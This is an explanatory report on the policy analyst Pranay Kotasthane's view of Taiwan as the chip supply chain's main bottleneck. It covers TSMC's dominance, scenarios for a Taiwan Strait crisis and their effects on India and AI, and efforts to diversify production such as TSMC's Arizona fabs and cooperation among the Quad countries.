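# Pranay Kotasthane on Taiwan and the concentration of advanced chip manufacturing

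## Why does Kotasthane see Taiwan as the chip supply chain's main bottleneck?

Pranay Kotasthane is an Indian policy analyst who writes about the geopolitics of semiconductors, the chips that process and store data in phones, cars, data centres and weapons. He is deputy director of the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, and chairs its High Tech Geopolitics Programme. His official biography, Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane*, says he previously worked on integrated circuits for mobile processors at two Fortune 500 companies. One was Texas Instruments, which he joined in 2007. He left chip design after seven years and, he recalls in The Seen and the Unseen's *The Semiconductor Wars*, a podcast episode from late 2023, more or less forgot about chips until 2019. By then the US government had restricted American chip sales to the Chinese companies ZTE and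 then Huawei, and chips, which he had regarded as a commodity, had become a matter of foreign policy.

In an April 2021 working paper for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, Kotasthane calls Taiwan the "most significant bottleneck in the global semiconductor supply chain". He is referring mainly to one stage of chipmaking. He later wrote a book, *When the Chips Are Down*, with the chip engineer Abhiram Manchi. It covers, among other questions, why the United States and Taiwan became powerhouses in chips while Russia and India fell behind, according to Takshashila Institution's *When the chips are down*.

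### From blueprint to packaged chip

Kotasthane (2021), in *Siliconpolitik*, divides chip production into three stages. In design, engineers draw up a chip's blueprint. This takes many skilled people and comparatively little machinery, though the engineers depend on specialised software from three suppliers, all operating from the United States, and often license ready-made processor cores from the British firm ARM. In fabrication, a factory called a fab turns the blueprint into circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. This stage requires enormous amounts of capital and relies on lithography machines from the Netherlands and light-sensitive chemicals from Japan, among other inputs. In assembly, testing and packaging, where labour costs matter most, workers and machines check the finished chips, enclose them and add the connections to the rest of the device.

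A single company can do all of this, and until the 1980s most chip companies did. For a long time, Intel made most of the chips it designed. Nvidia and Apple are fabless, which means they design chips but pay a foundry to make them. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design, and the largest is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. On the podcast, Manchi compares the whole process to a relay race in which one country finishes its part and hands the chip to the next.

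### Why so few firms make the chips

Kotasthane attributes the concentration of fabrication to the rising cost of keeping up with Moore's law, the pattern by which the number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years since the 1960s. He cites Rock's law, under which the capital cost of manufacturing doubles about every four years. A company that builds a fab must therefore soon raise a larger sum for the next one or fall behind. Each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, is named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. His example is the 5-nanometre plant that TSMC announced for Arizona in 2020, at a reported cost of $12 billion. Production was due by 2024, when, he pointed out, 5 nanometres would no longer be the cutting edge.

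*The Global Microchip Conflict* (Harit and Budania, 2026), a report for the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, puts the cost of designing a chip at under $50 million for the 65-nanometre node and roughly $500–600 million for 5 nanometres. A fab for the 65- to 28-nanometre nodes typically cost well under $1 billion, while total investment in a 5-nanometre fab can exceed $15–20 billion. A design budget covers only one chip, but a fab can make chips for many customers, so it makes sense for designers to share one. Kotasthane says in *The Seen and the Unseen* that contract manufacturers offered to take on the repeated investment, chip companies were glad to give it up, and thousands of fabless firms could start up without buying a fab.

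High fixed costs explain why there are few manufacturers but not why they are in Taiwan, which Kotasthane attributes in the interview to several factors. Wages were low in East Asia. Americans did not want a polluting industry near them, while Taiwanese firms accepted both the pollution and the capital cost of chipmaking. Taiwanese firms had experience in assembling electronics but little in chip design. American companies also transferred technology fairly freely to allies in the region, and less freely to China.

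The Taiwanese state also played a large part. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* traces the industry to ITRI, a government research institute that spun off the chipmaker UMC, which was Taiwan's most profitable company by 1985. ITRI's president, Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, doubted that Taiwan could design advanced chips that could compete abroad, so he decided to build on the country's strength in manufacturing, which led to the founding of TSMC in 1987. By 1995–96, design houses supplied 60% of TSMC's revenue, according to Computer History Museum's *Taiwan Rising*. Nvidia began working with TSMC around 1998, and Apple became a client in 2014.

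Kotasthane is wary of state-run industry and admits that he finds this history hard to square with his views. He tries to reconcile the two by stressing competition. Taiwan's government laboratory produced several private companies that had to compete for business, whereas India's government had two state firms interested in chips and told one of them to leave chipmaking to the other.

Experience then widened the gap. Some of the chips on any wafer fail, and whether the wafer makes money depends on its yield, the share of chips that work. Kotasthane says TSMC's real asset is a "recipe" for high yields that its engineers have refined over 30 or 40 years. Rivals can't buy this recipe, even though they can order the same machines.

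### What "metacritical" means

The working paper appeared six weeks after the first summit of the Quad (the United States, Japan, Australia and India), and its immediate purpose was to persuade the four governments to cooperate on chips. In October 2020 the Trump administration had listed semiconductors as one of 20 critical and emerging technologies, but Kotasthane argues that chips are "metacritical" because progress in most of the other technologies depends on them. His leading example is artificial intelligence. AI programs move huge amounts of data between processor and memory, which general-purpose processors do badly, so AI needs specialised chips with new architectures. He makes similar points about self-driving cars and 5G networks.

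This is a good argument for the importance of chips, but it supports the importance of Taiwan less directly. A new architecture is a matter of design, where American companies lead. The case for Taiwan also depends on designers of AI processors needing the newest nodes and having few places to buy them, which is easy to support today. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes record foundry sales partly to demand for AI processors, with the advanced processes that make them still in short supply.

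In Brookings' *India's technology competition with China* (2023), a podcast discussion, Kotasthane said that not all chips are strategic and that governments need a narrower definition of what is critical. He has also used his own term, "metacritical", more loosely over time. In the 2023 interview with Varma, he called chips metacritical because geopolitical, economic and technological pressures have all met in one industry, which is a broader idea than one technology depending on another.

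### Three risks and two kinds of chokepoint

Kotasthane names three systemic risks in the 2021 paper, where he cites an article that he had written with the analyst Jan-Peter Kleinhans in June 2020:

- Manufacturing and testing cluster in East Asia, so a local health, political or social crisis can halt every industry that uses chips.
- A single company dominates several highly specialised steps, and a late shipment from it can upset the production plans of thousands of others.
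- The supply chain has several chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that blocking one stops production downstream, and states can use them for political ends.

Dependence on a single dominant firm has deepened since Kotasthane wrote. TSMC reported record earnings for the third quarter of 2026 and was on course for 44% revenue growth over the year. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who thought the company's growing readiness to assert its bargaining power mattered more than the results. Depending on a dominant supplier can therefore hurt customers even when supply is not interrupted.

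The word "chokepoint" covers two dangers. One is that supply fails without anyone intending it. Kotasthane mentions drought in Taiwan and earthquakes in Japan, but his main example is the car industry during the pandemic. By one estimate, carmakers would lose $60.6 billion in revenue in 2021. In *Why no country can be 'aatmanirbhar' in semiconductor sector* (the Hindi word means self-reliant), an April 2025 article for the Indian magazine *The Week*, he explains how a swing in orders started the shortage without the loss of any factory. Orders for car chips collapsed, manufacturers switched the capacity to chips for laptops and data centres, and that capacity was no longer available when car sales recovered.

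The other danger is that a government deliberately denies supply. When Kotasthane wrote in 2021, the United States was barring TSMC from supplying Huawei. Washington could block sales between a Taiwanese firm and a Chinese one because TSMC depends on manufacturing equipment from an American company, Applied Materials. The Dutch company ASML is an even narrower bottleneck. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which chipmakers need at 5 nanometres and below. Manchi puts the price at about $180–200 million each. As of April 2021, the Dutch government had not granted ASML a licence to ship them to SMIC, China's leading foundry, and Kotasthane cites reports that the US government had advised the refusal.

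Spare capacity in another country is reasonable insurance against an earthquake, but it would have done little for Huawei if the second foundry also ran on American machines. Taiwan did not impose the denial in either case. Much of the world's chip supply passes through the island, but the power to shut it off lay at least partly with the governments that control TSMC's equipment. Kotasthane notes that Taiwan depends on Dutch machines and on American and European customers.

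A Chinese attack could bring both dangers at once, and in 2021 Kotasthane thought that companies and governments could no longer ignore the possibility. By late 2023 he was less alarmed, and told The Seen and the Unseen that Taiwan's importance to the industry is "overstated in the politics of today". He still thought an invasion would cause a shock, but he doubted that China could run the captured fabs and make the world buy from them, since ASML and the Japanese suppliers would stop deliveries. He therefore came to worry more about a halt in production than about Beijing withholding chips.

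### How large is Taiwan's share?

Estimates of Taiwan's share, including some in Kotasthane's own work, conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Foundry revenue is the money that customers pay contract manufacturers. It covers both old and new nodes but excludes most of what companies such as Intel make for themselves. Leading-edge output covers only the newest nodes. The most recent foundry share is a TrendForce estimate reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis for the research firm IDC, uses a much broader category that also includes packaging and companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips.

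| What the figure measures | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, foundry revenue | 73% | 2018 | Kotasthane, from a US Congressional Research Service report |
| Taiwan, outsourced assembly, testing and packaging revenue | 54% | 2018 | Kotasthane, same report |
| Taiwan, "advanced chips" | over 60% | article of April 2025 | Kotasthane |
| Taiwan, foundry revenue | over 60% | US Commerce Department page of December 2025 | Harit and Budania |
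| Taiwan, leading-edge output | over 90% | same page | Harit and Budania |
| TSMC alone, foundry revenue | 72.5% | second quarter of 2026 | Focus Taiwan |
| TSMC alone, "Foundry 2.0" revenue | 44% (forecast) | 2026 | Zeng |

Kotasthane's April 2025 figure differs from the others. He gives no source for it and does not say which nodes count as advanced. A broad definition might produce such a number, but it also matches the usual figure for foundry revenue, which he may have applied to advanced chips by mistake. The 90% figure is the better one for Taiwan's share of the newest chips.

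"Over 60%" is now too low even for foundry revenue. TSMC alone is well above it, and Harit and Budania count four Taiwanese companies among the world's ten largest foundries. TSMC now has about the share that all of Taiwan had in 2018, although the two estimates may not define the market identically. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*, a separate series, shows TSMC rising from 69% at the end of 2024 to 73% in early 2026. Its nearest competitors, Samsung and SMIC, have 5.9% and 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, a Taiwanese news report on the TrendForce data.

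Revenue is an imperfect measure of dependence on Taiwan. It rises when TSMC raises its prices, as it has done this year, and it includes chips that TSMC makes outside Taiwan. The 90% figure for leading-edge chips is closer to what Kotasthane means by a bottleneck, but TSMC is no longer the only manufacturer at the newest node. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. TSMC began to earn revenue from its own 2-nanometre process in the following quarter. The 90% figure may well still be right, since the release of a first product doesn't show how many chips a company is making.

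## What would a Taiwan Strait crisis do to computing, AI and India's economy?

Kotasthane has said far more about why the world depends on Taiwan than about what would happen if its fabs stopped. The three statements cited here are brief and don't model a crisis. In the 2021 working paper, he warns in a single sentence about a Chinese attack and takeover of the fabs, after mentioning reports of growing cyberattacks on Taiwan's chip industry. In an April 2025 article for *The Week*, he writes that an invasion could disrupt industries worldwide and force the United States and its allies to react. In December 2025, he told a webinar on India-Japan cooperation that any disruption in Taiwan would have global consequences, according to the transcript, Mizuho India Japan Study Centre's *All-in on Chips* (2025).

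Kotasthane's (2025) webinar slides, *Siliconpolitik v2025*, go a little further. He calls a blockade or invasion a "black swan", a rare event with severe effects, but rates a glut of mature-node chips as likely. He expects either a blockade or an invasion to cause shortages for at least two to three years. Both advanced and mature chips would run short, because TSMC and the smaller Taiwanese foundry UMC have a large presence in both. He gives no calculation for this estimate. It is plausible if fighting wrecks the fabs, since he allows at least four years for India's first commercial fab to begin production. It looks too long for a brief blockade that leaves the fabs intact.

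### Three scenarios from a workshop

Takshashila's fullest study is by three of Kotasthane's colleagues. *Faultlines & Fallouts* (Kewalramani, Saxena and Kumar, 2025) reports on a workshop with people from the chip industry, banking, venture capital, universities and policy research. The participants gave their judgements about three scenarios and did not measure or model anything.

In the first scenario, China blockades Taiwan without starting an open war. Insurers suspend cover for East Asian shipping lanes, and Taiwan's chip exports fall sharply. In India, parts vendors, contract electronics manufacturers and the brands they supply would run short at the same time. Participants expected companies to appeal first to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology for emergency supplies, and investors to lower their valuations of start-ups that depend on hardware. They thought a blockade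 was the most likely of the three scenarios in the next five years, because China prefers force short of war.

Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial news company, is less sure of that. In a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), its analysts say a total blockade is unlikely because it could escalate into war without giving China control of the island. They think tension will most likely rise further without a major crisis. The workshop did not include that outcome as an option, which may explain part of the difference.

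Participants judged the second scenario, an invasion followed by a long war, the most damaging economically. Western governments would impose sanctions, Beijing would retaliate, investors would pull money out of China and the renminbi would fall. India's import bill would rise with energy and commodity prices. Frozen assets at Chinese banks would also hold up letters of credit, the bank guarantees that exporters rely on for payment. China might withhold rare earths and other industrial inputs, or it might flood markets with cheap goods to keep its economy growing. Multinational companies would leave China, but participants warned India not to count on receiving them, because relocation is slow and frightened investors may prefer gold and dollars to an emerging market.

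A swift Chinese victory would do the least economic damage at first. Beijing would take over Taiwan's chip industry and ports, Western sanctions would be milder than in a long war, and markets would settle after a panic. But participants considered this the most politically disruptive outcome because it would expose the limits of American power. India's neighbours would probably move closer to Beijing, and India might have to make economic concessions to avoid territorial or political ones.

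### Why India cannot rely on a stockpile

The workshop rejected stockpiling chips as a strategy against a blockade, though countries store oil for that purpose. Chips change quickly, so a stockpile soon goes out of date. A car or an industrial machine also needs many different chips, and a large stock of one type doesn't help if another runs out. Kewalramani and colleagues add that Indian companies have very limited capacity to hold stock, and that a blockade could outlast whatever they held.

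Buyers can't easily switch to another supplier either. According to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), a company changing its source of chips must alter its software design and obtain new certification, both of which can take a long time. Workshop participants found almost no alternative to Taiwan for the most advanced chips, at 7 nanometres and below, and thought the affected countries would have to negotiate with China for supplies.

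The workshop did recommend storing raw materials such as chemicals and rare earths, which last longer than chips stay useful. Chipmakers have already done this with neon. A handful of Ukrainian firms once supplied 90% of the purified neon that the American chip industry used. *Taiwan's Semiconductor Dominance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how the largest chipmakers began to diversify their supply and build up stocks after Russia's 2014 invasion, and so were ready for the war of 2022. CSIS doubts that any such preparation could adequately protect the world economy from losing Taiwan's chips.

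The case against stockpiling is weaker for older chips. A carmaker that will use the same mature-node controller for years could sensibly keep several months' supply. That would give it more time to respond to a blockade, which is expected to exhaust chip inventories within weeks, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal.

### How much of India's supply comes from Taiwan?

India buys only about 15% of its imported chips, by value, directly from Taiwan and about 55% from China and Hong Kong, according to Kewalramani and colleagues. Eri Ikeda, an economist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told the Mizuho India Japan Study Centre webinar that the share from China and Hong Kong has exceeded 50–70% in some years.

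Trade statistics like these record where a shipment came from, which may not be where the chip was made. A foundry in Taiwan can make a chip that a plant in China then packages or a distributor in Hong Kong resells. So the figures don't by themselves show that India has more to fear from a quarrel with China than from a blockade of Taiwan.

Suppose India imports $100 worth of chips, with $15 worth from Taiwan, $55 from China and Hong Kong, and $30 from everywhere else. Suppose also that Taiwanese fabs made two-fifths of the chips from China and Hong Kong, worth $22, and one-fifth of the chips from elsewhere, worth $6. India would really depend on Taiwan for $43 of every $100 in chip imports, almost three times the direct share. The two fractions are invented, and the true ones could be much lower or higher.

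Even a corrected figure would omit the chips that reach India inside finished phones and servers, since these do not count as chip imports. Value is also a poor guide to importance, because a missing part worth a dollar can stop a factory from finishing a car. The distinction between the two sources might hardly matter in a war. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China halts its own chip exports, so India would lose most of the 55% along with the 15%.

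### What the workshop advises

The workshop mainly advises the Indian government to act before a crisis. Kewalramani and colleagues recommend an emergency semiconductor taskforce under the electronics and commerce ministries, while the foreign ministry negotiates emergency access to foundries in countries such as Singapore, Japan and the United States. They also recommend that India agree in advance on access to Taiwanese-owned fabs in Germany and the United States, and sign contracts for rare earths. The navy and large shipping companies would prepare to carry critical components, and insurers would guarantee war-risk cover on selected routes.

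The report proposes two public funds. One would rescue start-ups, buy foreign companies and provide emergency support. The other would guarantee loans to small and medium-sized businesses and keep credit available across the sector. In slides from the same month, Kotasthane also calls for flexible sovereign funds to support domestic firms and start-ups. He adds that India should pool its domestic buyers' orders and encourage those buyers to use foundries outside Taiwan.

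The workshop suggests that companies take a "China+2" approach, keeping some suppliers in China, developing others in India and adding a third country such as Vietnam or Mexico. It also urges them to arrange backup design and manufacturing agreements with foundries outside Taiwan. If China won quickly, India would try to keep its strategic autonomy while investing heavily in chip manufacturing tied to the American market. It would also offer incentives to fabs leaving the region and screen technology partnerships with Chinese firms more strictly.

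The funds could keep a good company in business through a shortage but could not supply it with chips. The access agreements are the more valuable proposal because they address the shortage itself, but they are also harder to rely on. In a crisis, every customer of a fab in Arizona or Dresden would want more of its output, and the host government might insist on serving its own industries first. India would have a stronger claim if its companies were already regular customers or had paid to reserve capacity.

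### What would happen to AI

Existing AI systems would keep working during a blockade because the processors that train and run them sit in data centres around the world. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Taipei Times (2026) describes a report that likewise traces nearly all of the world's AI computing power to a single foundry on the island.

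New supply would stop early in a crisis, even if no missile hit a fab. Finished chips could not leave Taiwan, and the fabs could not import the materials and fuel they need. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?*, Taiwan imports 97% of its energy. Chips already in transit or in warehouses would keep reaching customers for a few more weeks.

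A Taiwan Strait crisis would first slow the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes AI computing capacity as growing exponentially, so a large part of the stock at any moment is new. If that stock were doubling every year, a one-year halt in the supply of new chips would leave the world with half the computing power it had expected, even if all existing chips kept working. AI companies would have to divide a fixed amount of computing between training new models and serving existing users. They would also miss the gains from newer designs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 of 2022 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016.

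The next problem would be replacing processors as they fail. Operators would use up their spares, strip parts from broken machines and keep old equipment they had planned to retire. Capacity would then shrink slowly.

AI firms might try to move production to the remaining leading-edge fabs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's production of advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Even if Taiwan accounts for 90% of leading-edge output, the other 10% is close to what those designers used that year, and they could probably outbid phone makers for it. But Samsung or Intel can't make a chip designed for TSMC's process without changes to the design, and AI's demand for advanced wafers has risen since 2025.

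Packaging is a worse problem. The same four companies used over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting a processor and its memory side by side. They also used over 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value. These two inputs limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the dies did, so spare dies from another country would be of little use without somewhere to package them. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so a war that closed the region's shipping lanes would threaten the memory supply too.

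Phones would fare worse than AI systems, because people replace them often. The Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal estimates that a war could cut iPhone sales by more than 90% and, once shops had sold their stock, global smartphone sales by as much as 80%. PC revenue would fall by 30–40%. Intel, which supplies more than 70% of PC processors, could fill some of the gap.

### What a crisis would cost

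Bloomberg's analysts estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year. They expect India's GDP to fall by 8%, the European Union's by 10.9% and South Korea's by 23%. The table gives their estimates for the three scenarios that involve conflict or tension.

| Fall in GDP in the first year | World | China | United States |
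|---|---|---|---|
| War | 9.6% | 11% | 6.6% |
| Full blockade | 5.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Higher tension without a major crisis | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Bloomberg estimates that Taiwan has 62% of global capacity for cutting-edge logic chips, which do the processing, and 31% for less advanced ones. It assumes that industries using chips shrink in line with the supply, so a blockade would cut output of advanced electronics by about 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by about 30%. In a war, lost Chinese exports and disrupted shipping would raise those losses to 75% and 65% outside China. The analysts use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace the damage to other industries, for example from carmakers to steel mills. They also add the effects of tariffs, closed ports and falling financial markets.

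Several of these assumptions could be badly wrong. The analysts modelled both the war and the blockade as lasting a full year to make the scenarios comparable, although they think a war of a few months is plausible and expect a blockade to end well before a year is out. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any loss of Chinese critical minerals, and the analysts warn that a crash in AI-related shares could exceed the financial shock they modelled. If every chip-dependent industry stopped completely, the war's cost would pass 15% of world GDP. The 62% share measures capacity, and if the usual 90% figure is nearer the truth for the chips in phones and AI servers, Bloomberg's blockade estimate for those industries is too low.

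Chatham House gives losses of 5% for a blockade and nearly 10% for a war, and the Takshashila workshop used 10% for a long war, but both took their numbers from Bloomberg, so they don't independently confirm its estimates. The Institute for Economics and Peace in Sydney separately estimated that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world GDP, with almost 60% of the loss falling on China and Taiwan, as Taipei Times (2023) reported. That is about half of Bloomberg's percentage for a blockade. A blockade would be very costly on either estimate, but nobody knows the cost to within a factor of two.

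Bloomberg does not break down India's 8% loss. In its model, American allies such as Japan and the European Union impose tariffs on China, but India is not listed as an ally. India would therefore suffer most of this loss even if it stayed out of the fight and kept trading with both sides.

### Would the chips deter an attack?

The prospect of a loss on this scale might prevent a war. The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island, because an attack would wreck China's own economy and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. Bloomberg estimates that China would lose a larger share of its GDP than the United States in either a war or a blockade, which supports the first of these reasons.

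The workshop's participants doubted that this would restrain Beijing. They raised the possibility that "TSMC might not be a factor" in a decision to attack, because Chinese leaders may assume that they can use its capacity afterwards. Bloomberg's analysts also give chips a minor role in explaining China's caution. They stress the risk that an invasion would fail, which would be catastrophic for a Communist Party that has staked its legitimacy on unification. They think Beijing might attack despite the risks if it believed that Taiwan was about to separate permanently.

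Kotasthane argued in 2023 that Beijing would be wrong to expect working fabs, because ASML and the Japanese suppliers would stop deliveries. Workshop participants heard a similar point. Kewalramani and colleagues cite a warning from Mark Liu, a former chair of TSMC, that an invasion could leave its plants inoperable, and they expect skilled engineers to flee. Much of TSMC's advantage lies in what those engineers know about raising yields, so this is a strong argument that China could not simply take over the business. But the argument depends on foreign governments keeping up their embargo, and in the workshop's third scenario, sanctions after a quick victory are limited. It also removes only one motive for an attack. Beijing might still want the island for political reasons, even if broken fabs made victory less profitable.

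Moving production abroad may weaken whatever protection the chips provide. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observes in discussing TSMC's $100 billion expansion plan that the shield relies on the company remaining irreplaceable. CSET's *Taiwan's Flagship Chip Maker Charts a Future Beyond Taiwan* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article on how that expansion is challenging the idea that chips alone can deter China. The workshop's participants thought Beijing would even welcome a blockade that drove customers to other countries, since Taiwan would then matter less to the rest of the world.

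This complicates Kotasthane's case for Indian companies using foundries outside Taiwan. If companies in every country did the same, a crisis would do less harm but might become more likely. The added risk is probably small for now, since Chatham House expects alternative sources of supply to take decades to build. And if the workshop is right that chips barely affect Beijing's decision, moving orders out of Taiwan would weaken deterrence very little.

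## What can diversification achieve, and where does it stop?

Kotasthane wants the world to depend less on Taiwan, but he doesn't think any country should respond by trying to make all its own chips. When he wrote his 2021 working paper, the United States, India and Japan were all offering or considering subsidies for domestic production. Kotasthane allowed that such schemes might create a few national champions. His argument that they would not create self-sufficiency has two premises and a conclusion:

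1. A fab that makes chips profitably today may need another very large investment within three or four years to keep doing so.
2. Fabrication is only one step, so a country with excellent fabs still depends on others for the rest.
3. Therefore no country, however rich, can realistically expect to supply itself.

He uses Intel as an example of dependence on suppliers: it had its own fabs but still needed 450 supplier factories and 16,000 suppliers around the world. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Quad must do to build a resilient semiconductor chain* cites an industry estimate that making a typical chip involves at least four countries and 25,000 miles of travel.

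Dependence on suppliers by itself rules out self-sufficiency, whatever a fab costs. The need to reinvest is a weaker argument against it, since a rich government could decide to keep paying. In a 2021 interview with Scroll.in, Kotasthane said it was very unlikely that even the United States could sustain the expense.

### Redundancy and expertise

Kotasthane proposes two other goals. The main one is redundancy, meaning enough alternative capacity around the world that no adversary can dominate the supply chain. The secondary one is for friendly countries to have enough expertise at every stage to outpace an adversary, and to constrain it if relations worsen. The adversary he has in mind is China. Neither goal requires one country to make everything, and he thinks countries can reach both only by working together.

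The wish to constrain China is hard to reconcile with what he said later in an interview with Pranav Agarwal, *Pranay Kotasthane on navigating an uncertain world*. There he compares control over a resource to a card that loses value as soon as someone plays it. He applies this to chips as well as minerals. When the United States refuses to supply chips, he says, other countries realise they must develop their own. Each attempt to constrain China therefore gives it another reason to build a rival supply chain.

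### What TSMC has built in Arizona

Kotasthane illustrated the cost of reinvestment with the fab that TSMC had announced for Arizona. TSMC then added a second fab to the plan (TSMC, 2022) and has since expanded the plan several times. The latest expansion brings the planned total to 12 plants, including packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

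| Date | Total planned investment | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion | One fab, making 5 nm chips from 2024 |
| December 2022 | About $40 billion | Two fabs, making 4 nm chips from 2024 and 3 nm chips from 2026 |
| By April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four more fabs and packaging plants |

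President Trump put the total at $365 billion on 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab. TSMC corrected him the same day, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

Most of this is still a plan. Only the first fab is making chips, in volume at 4 nanometres since late 2024. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) cites Apple as saying that the fab is producing more than 100 million chips for Apple products this year. The City of Phoenix, which has an interest in the project's success, describes the yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. If they are, TSMC can take its "recipe" for high yields abroad.

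The second fab's schedule has been less steady. TSMC first promised 3-nanometre chips for 2026, then postponed them to 2028. It later moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The third fab should make 2-nanometre chips and a later generation called A16 by the end of the decade. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the fourth fab's site was being prepared in July. TSMC has given no production date for the fifth.

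Kotasthane was right that the first fab would open behind the leading edge, as TSMC was already making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan by then. A speaker at a Tokyo seminar, quoted by Taiwan News, put the American fabs about two and a half years behind Taiwan, but he assumed that Arizona could already make 3-nanometre chips. TSMC first earned revenue from 2-nanometre chips in the second quarter of 2026, and its own dates suggest that Arizona could be three or four years behind at that node. Taiwan's government wants to preserve a lead, and promised in July to work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

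Kotasthane was also right that each new generation of chips would need another huge investment. But he thought governments would have to keep providing the money, and doubted they could. In Arizona, TSMC has committed most of the money itself. American pressure helped, and the Commerce Department credits the latest $100 billion to a trade deal with Taiwan in January 2026. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributes it to several years of strong demand from American customers. Both explanations are probably true, and the AI boom has made the investment much easier to justify than it looked in 2021.

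The Arizona fab didn't need the newest node to make money, either. TrendForce reports that it made a profit of NT$16.1 billion (roughly US$500 million) in 2025 after losing NT$14.3 billion the year before. According to Kotasthane's own paper, electric vehicles and 5G radios will keep using chips of 28 nanometres and above. His point about reinvestment therefore applies to a country that wants to stay at the leading edge, but it is too strong for one that would settle for a dependable supply of slightly older chips.

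### How much of TSMC has moved?

Arizona is still a very small part of TSMC's capacity. TSMC reports that its total annual capacity passed 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month. On its Arizona project page, the company says only that the site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. Even 90,000 a month would be about 6% of the 2025 total, and with one fab running, the current share is probably nearer 2%.

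A TrendForce forecast from March 2025 also put the American share of TSMC's output at 6%, but not until 2035, with Taiwan keeping more than 80%. SemiMedia's *TSMC expands US investment, Taiwan to retain over 80% capacity by 2030* (2025) reported the forecast before TSMC added the last $100 billion, so the American share may well end up higher. Arizona's share of advanced chips is also larger than its share of all wafers, because it makes no older chips.

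TSMC also plans to build 16 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, according to economy minister Kung Ming-hsin, who says the United States will never have as many (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun has rejected moving 40% of the island's chip capacity to the United States and said that investment abroad would go ahead only alongside growth at home.

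TSMC's other foreign fabs do little to reduce the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan. Its plant in Nanjing, in mainland China, has roughly 3% of the company's capacity but would be of little use to China's opponents in a war. The fab in Kumamoto, Japan, makes chips on older nodes and lost NT$9.8 billion in 2025.

### Could American subsidies backfire?

In a February 2024 article for Project Syndicate, Hsieh, Lin and Shih criticised the CHIPS and Science Act, which offered $52 billion in subsidies to bring chipmaking to the United States. They argued that its design would probably weaken TSMC, and with it Taiwan's security, without making the supply of chips safe. In their view, the industry works well because each company specialises. TSMC improves by doing only contract manufacturing, and its suppliers and customers benefit. They add that specialisation has increased capacity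 at every stage, making the industry better able to absorb swings in demand. The car industry's chip shortage during the pandemic is hard to reconcile with that claim.

TSMC has not weakened so far. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, even though its foreign fabs pulled the figure down, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's earnings call. Investors still worry that expansion abroad will squeeze profits, as Chen (2026) noted in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*. A company with this much demand can absorb the cost of some expensive factories, but they might become a heavier burden if AI spending fell. The other half of the objection has more support, since almost all of TSMC's capacity is still in Taiwan.

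### The Quad as an alternative

Kotasthane preferred cooperation to a subsidy race, and in 2021 he thought the Quad was the best place to start. Its members have different strengths. American firms earned 62% of global fabless revenue in 2018. Japanese firms met nearly 70% of the demand for etching gas, which removes unwanted material from a chip, and two of them supplied 57% of silicon wafers. Australia has minerals such as gallium and lithium, and India has many design engineers.

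The 2021 paper proposes that the four governments:

- pool money in a consortium to build fabs across their countries, including fabs for older nodes, and give Quad companies preferential access to them;
- develop shared standards, including RISC-V, a free alternative to the processor instruction sets that Intel and ARM control, and methods for making chips from gallium nitride;
- make visas, technology transfer and joint research easier for chip companies;
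- help to pay for design software, whose cost discourages Indian firms from developing their own chips;
- bring their patent, contract and export-control rules closer together.

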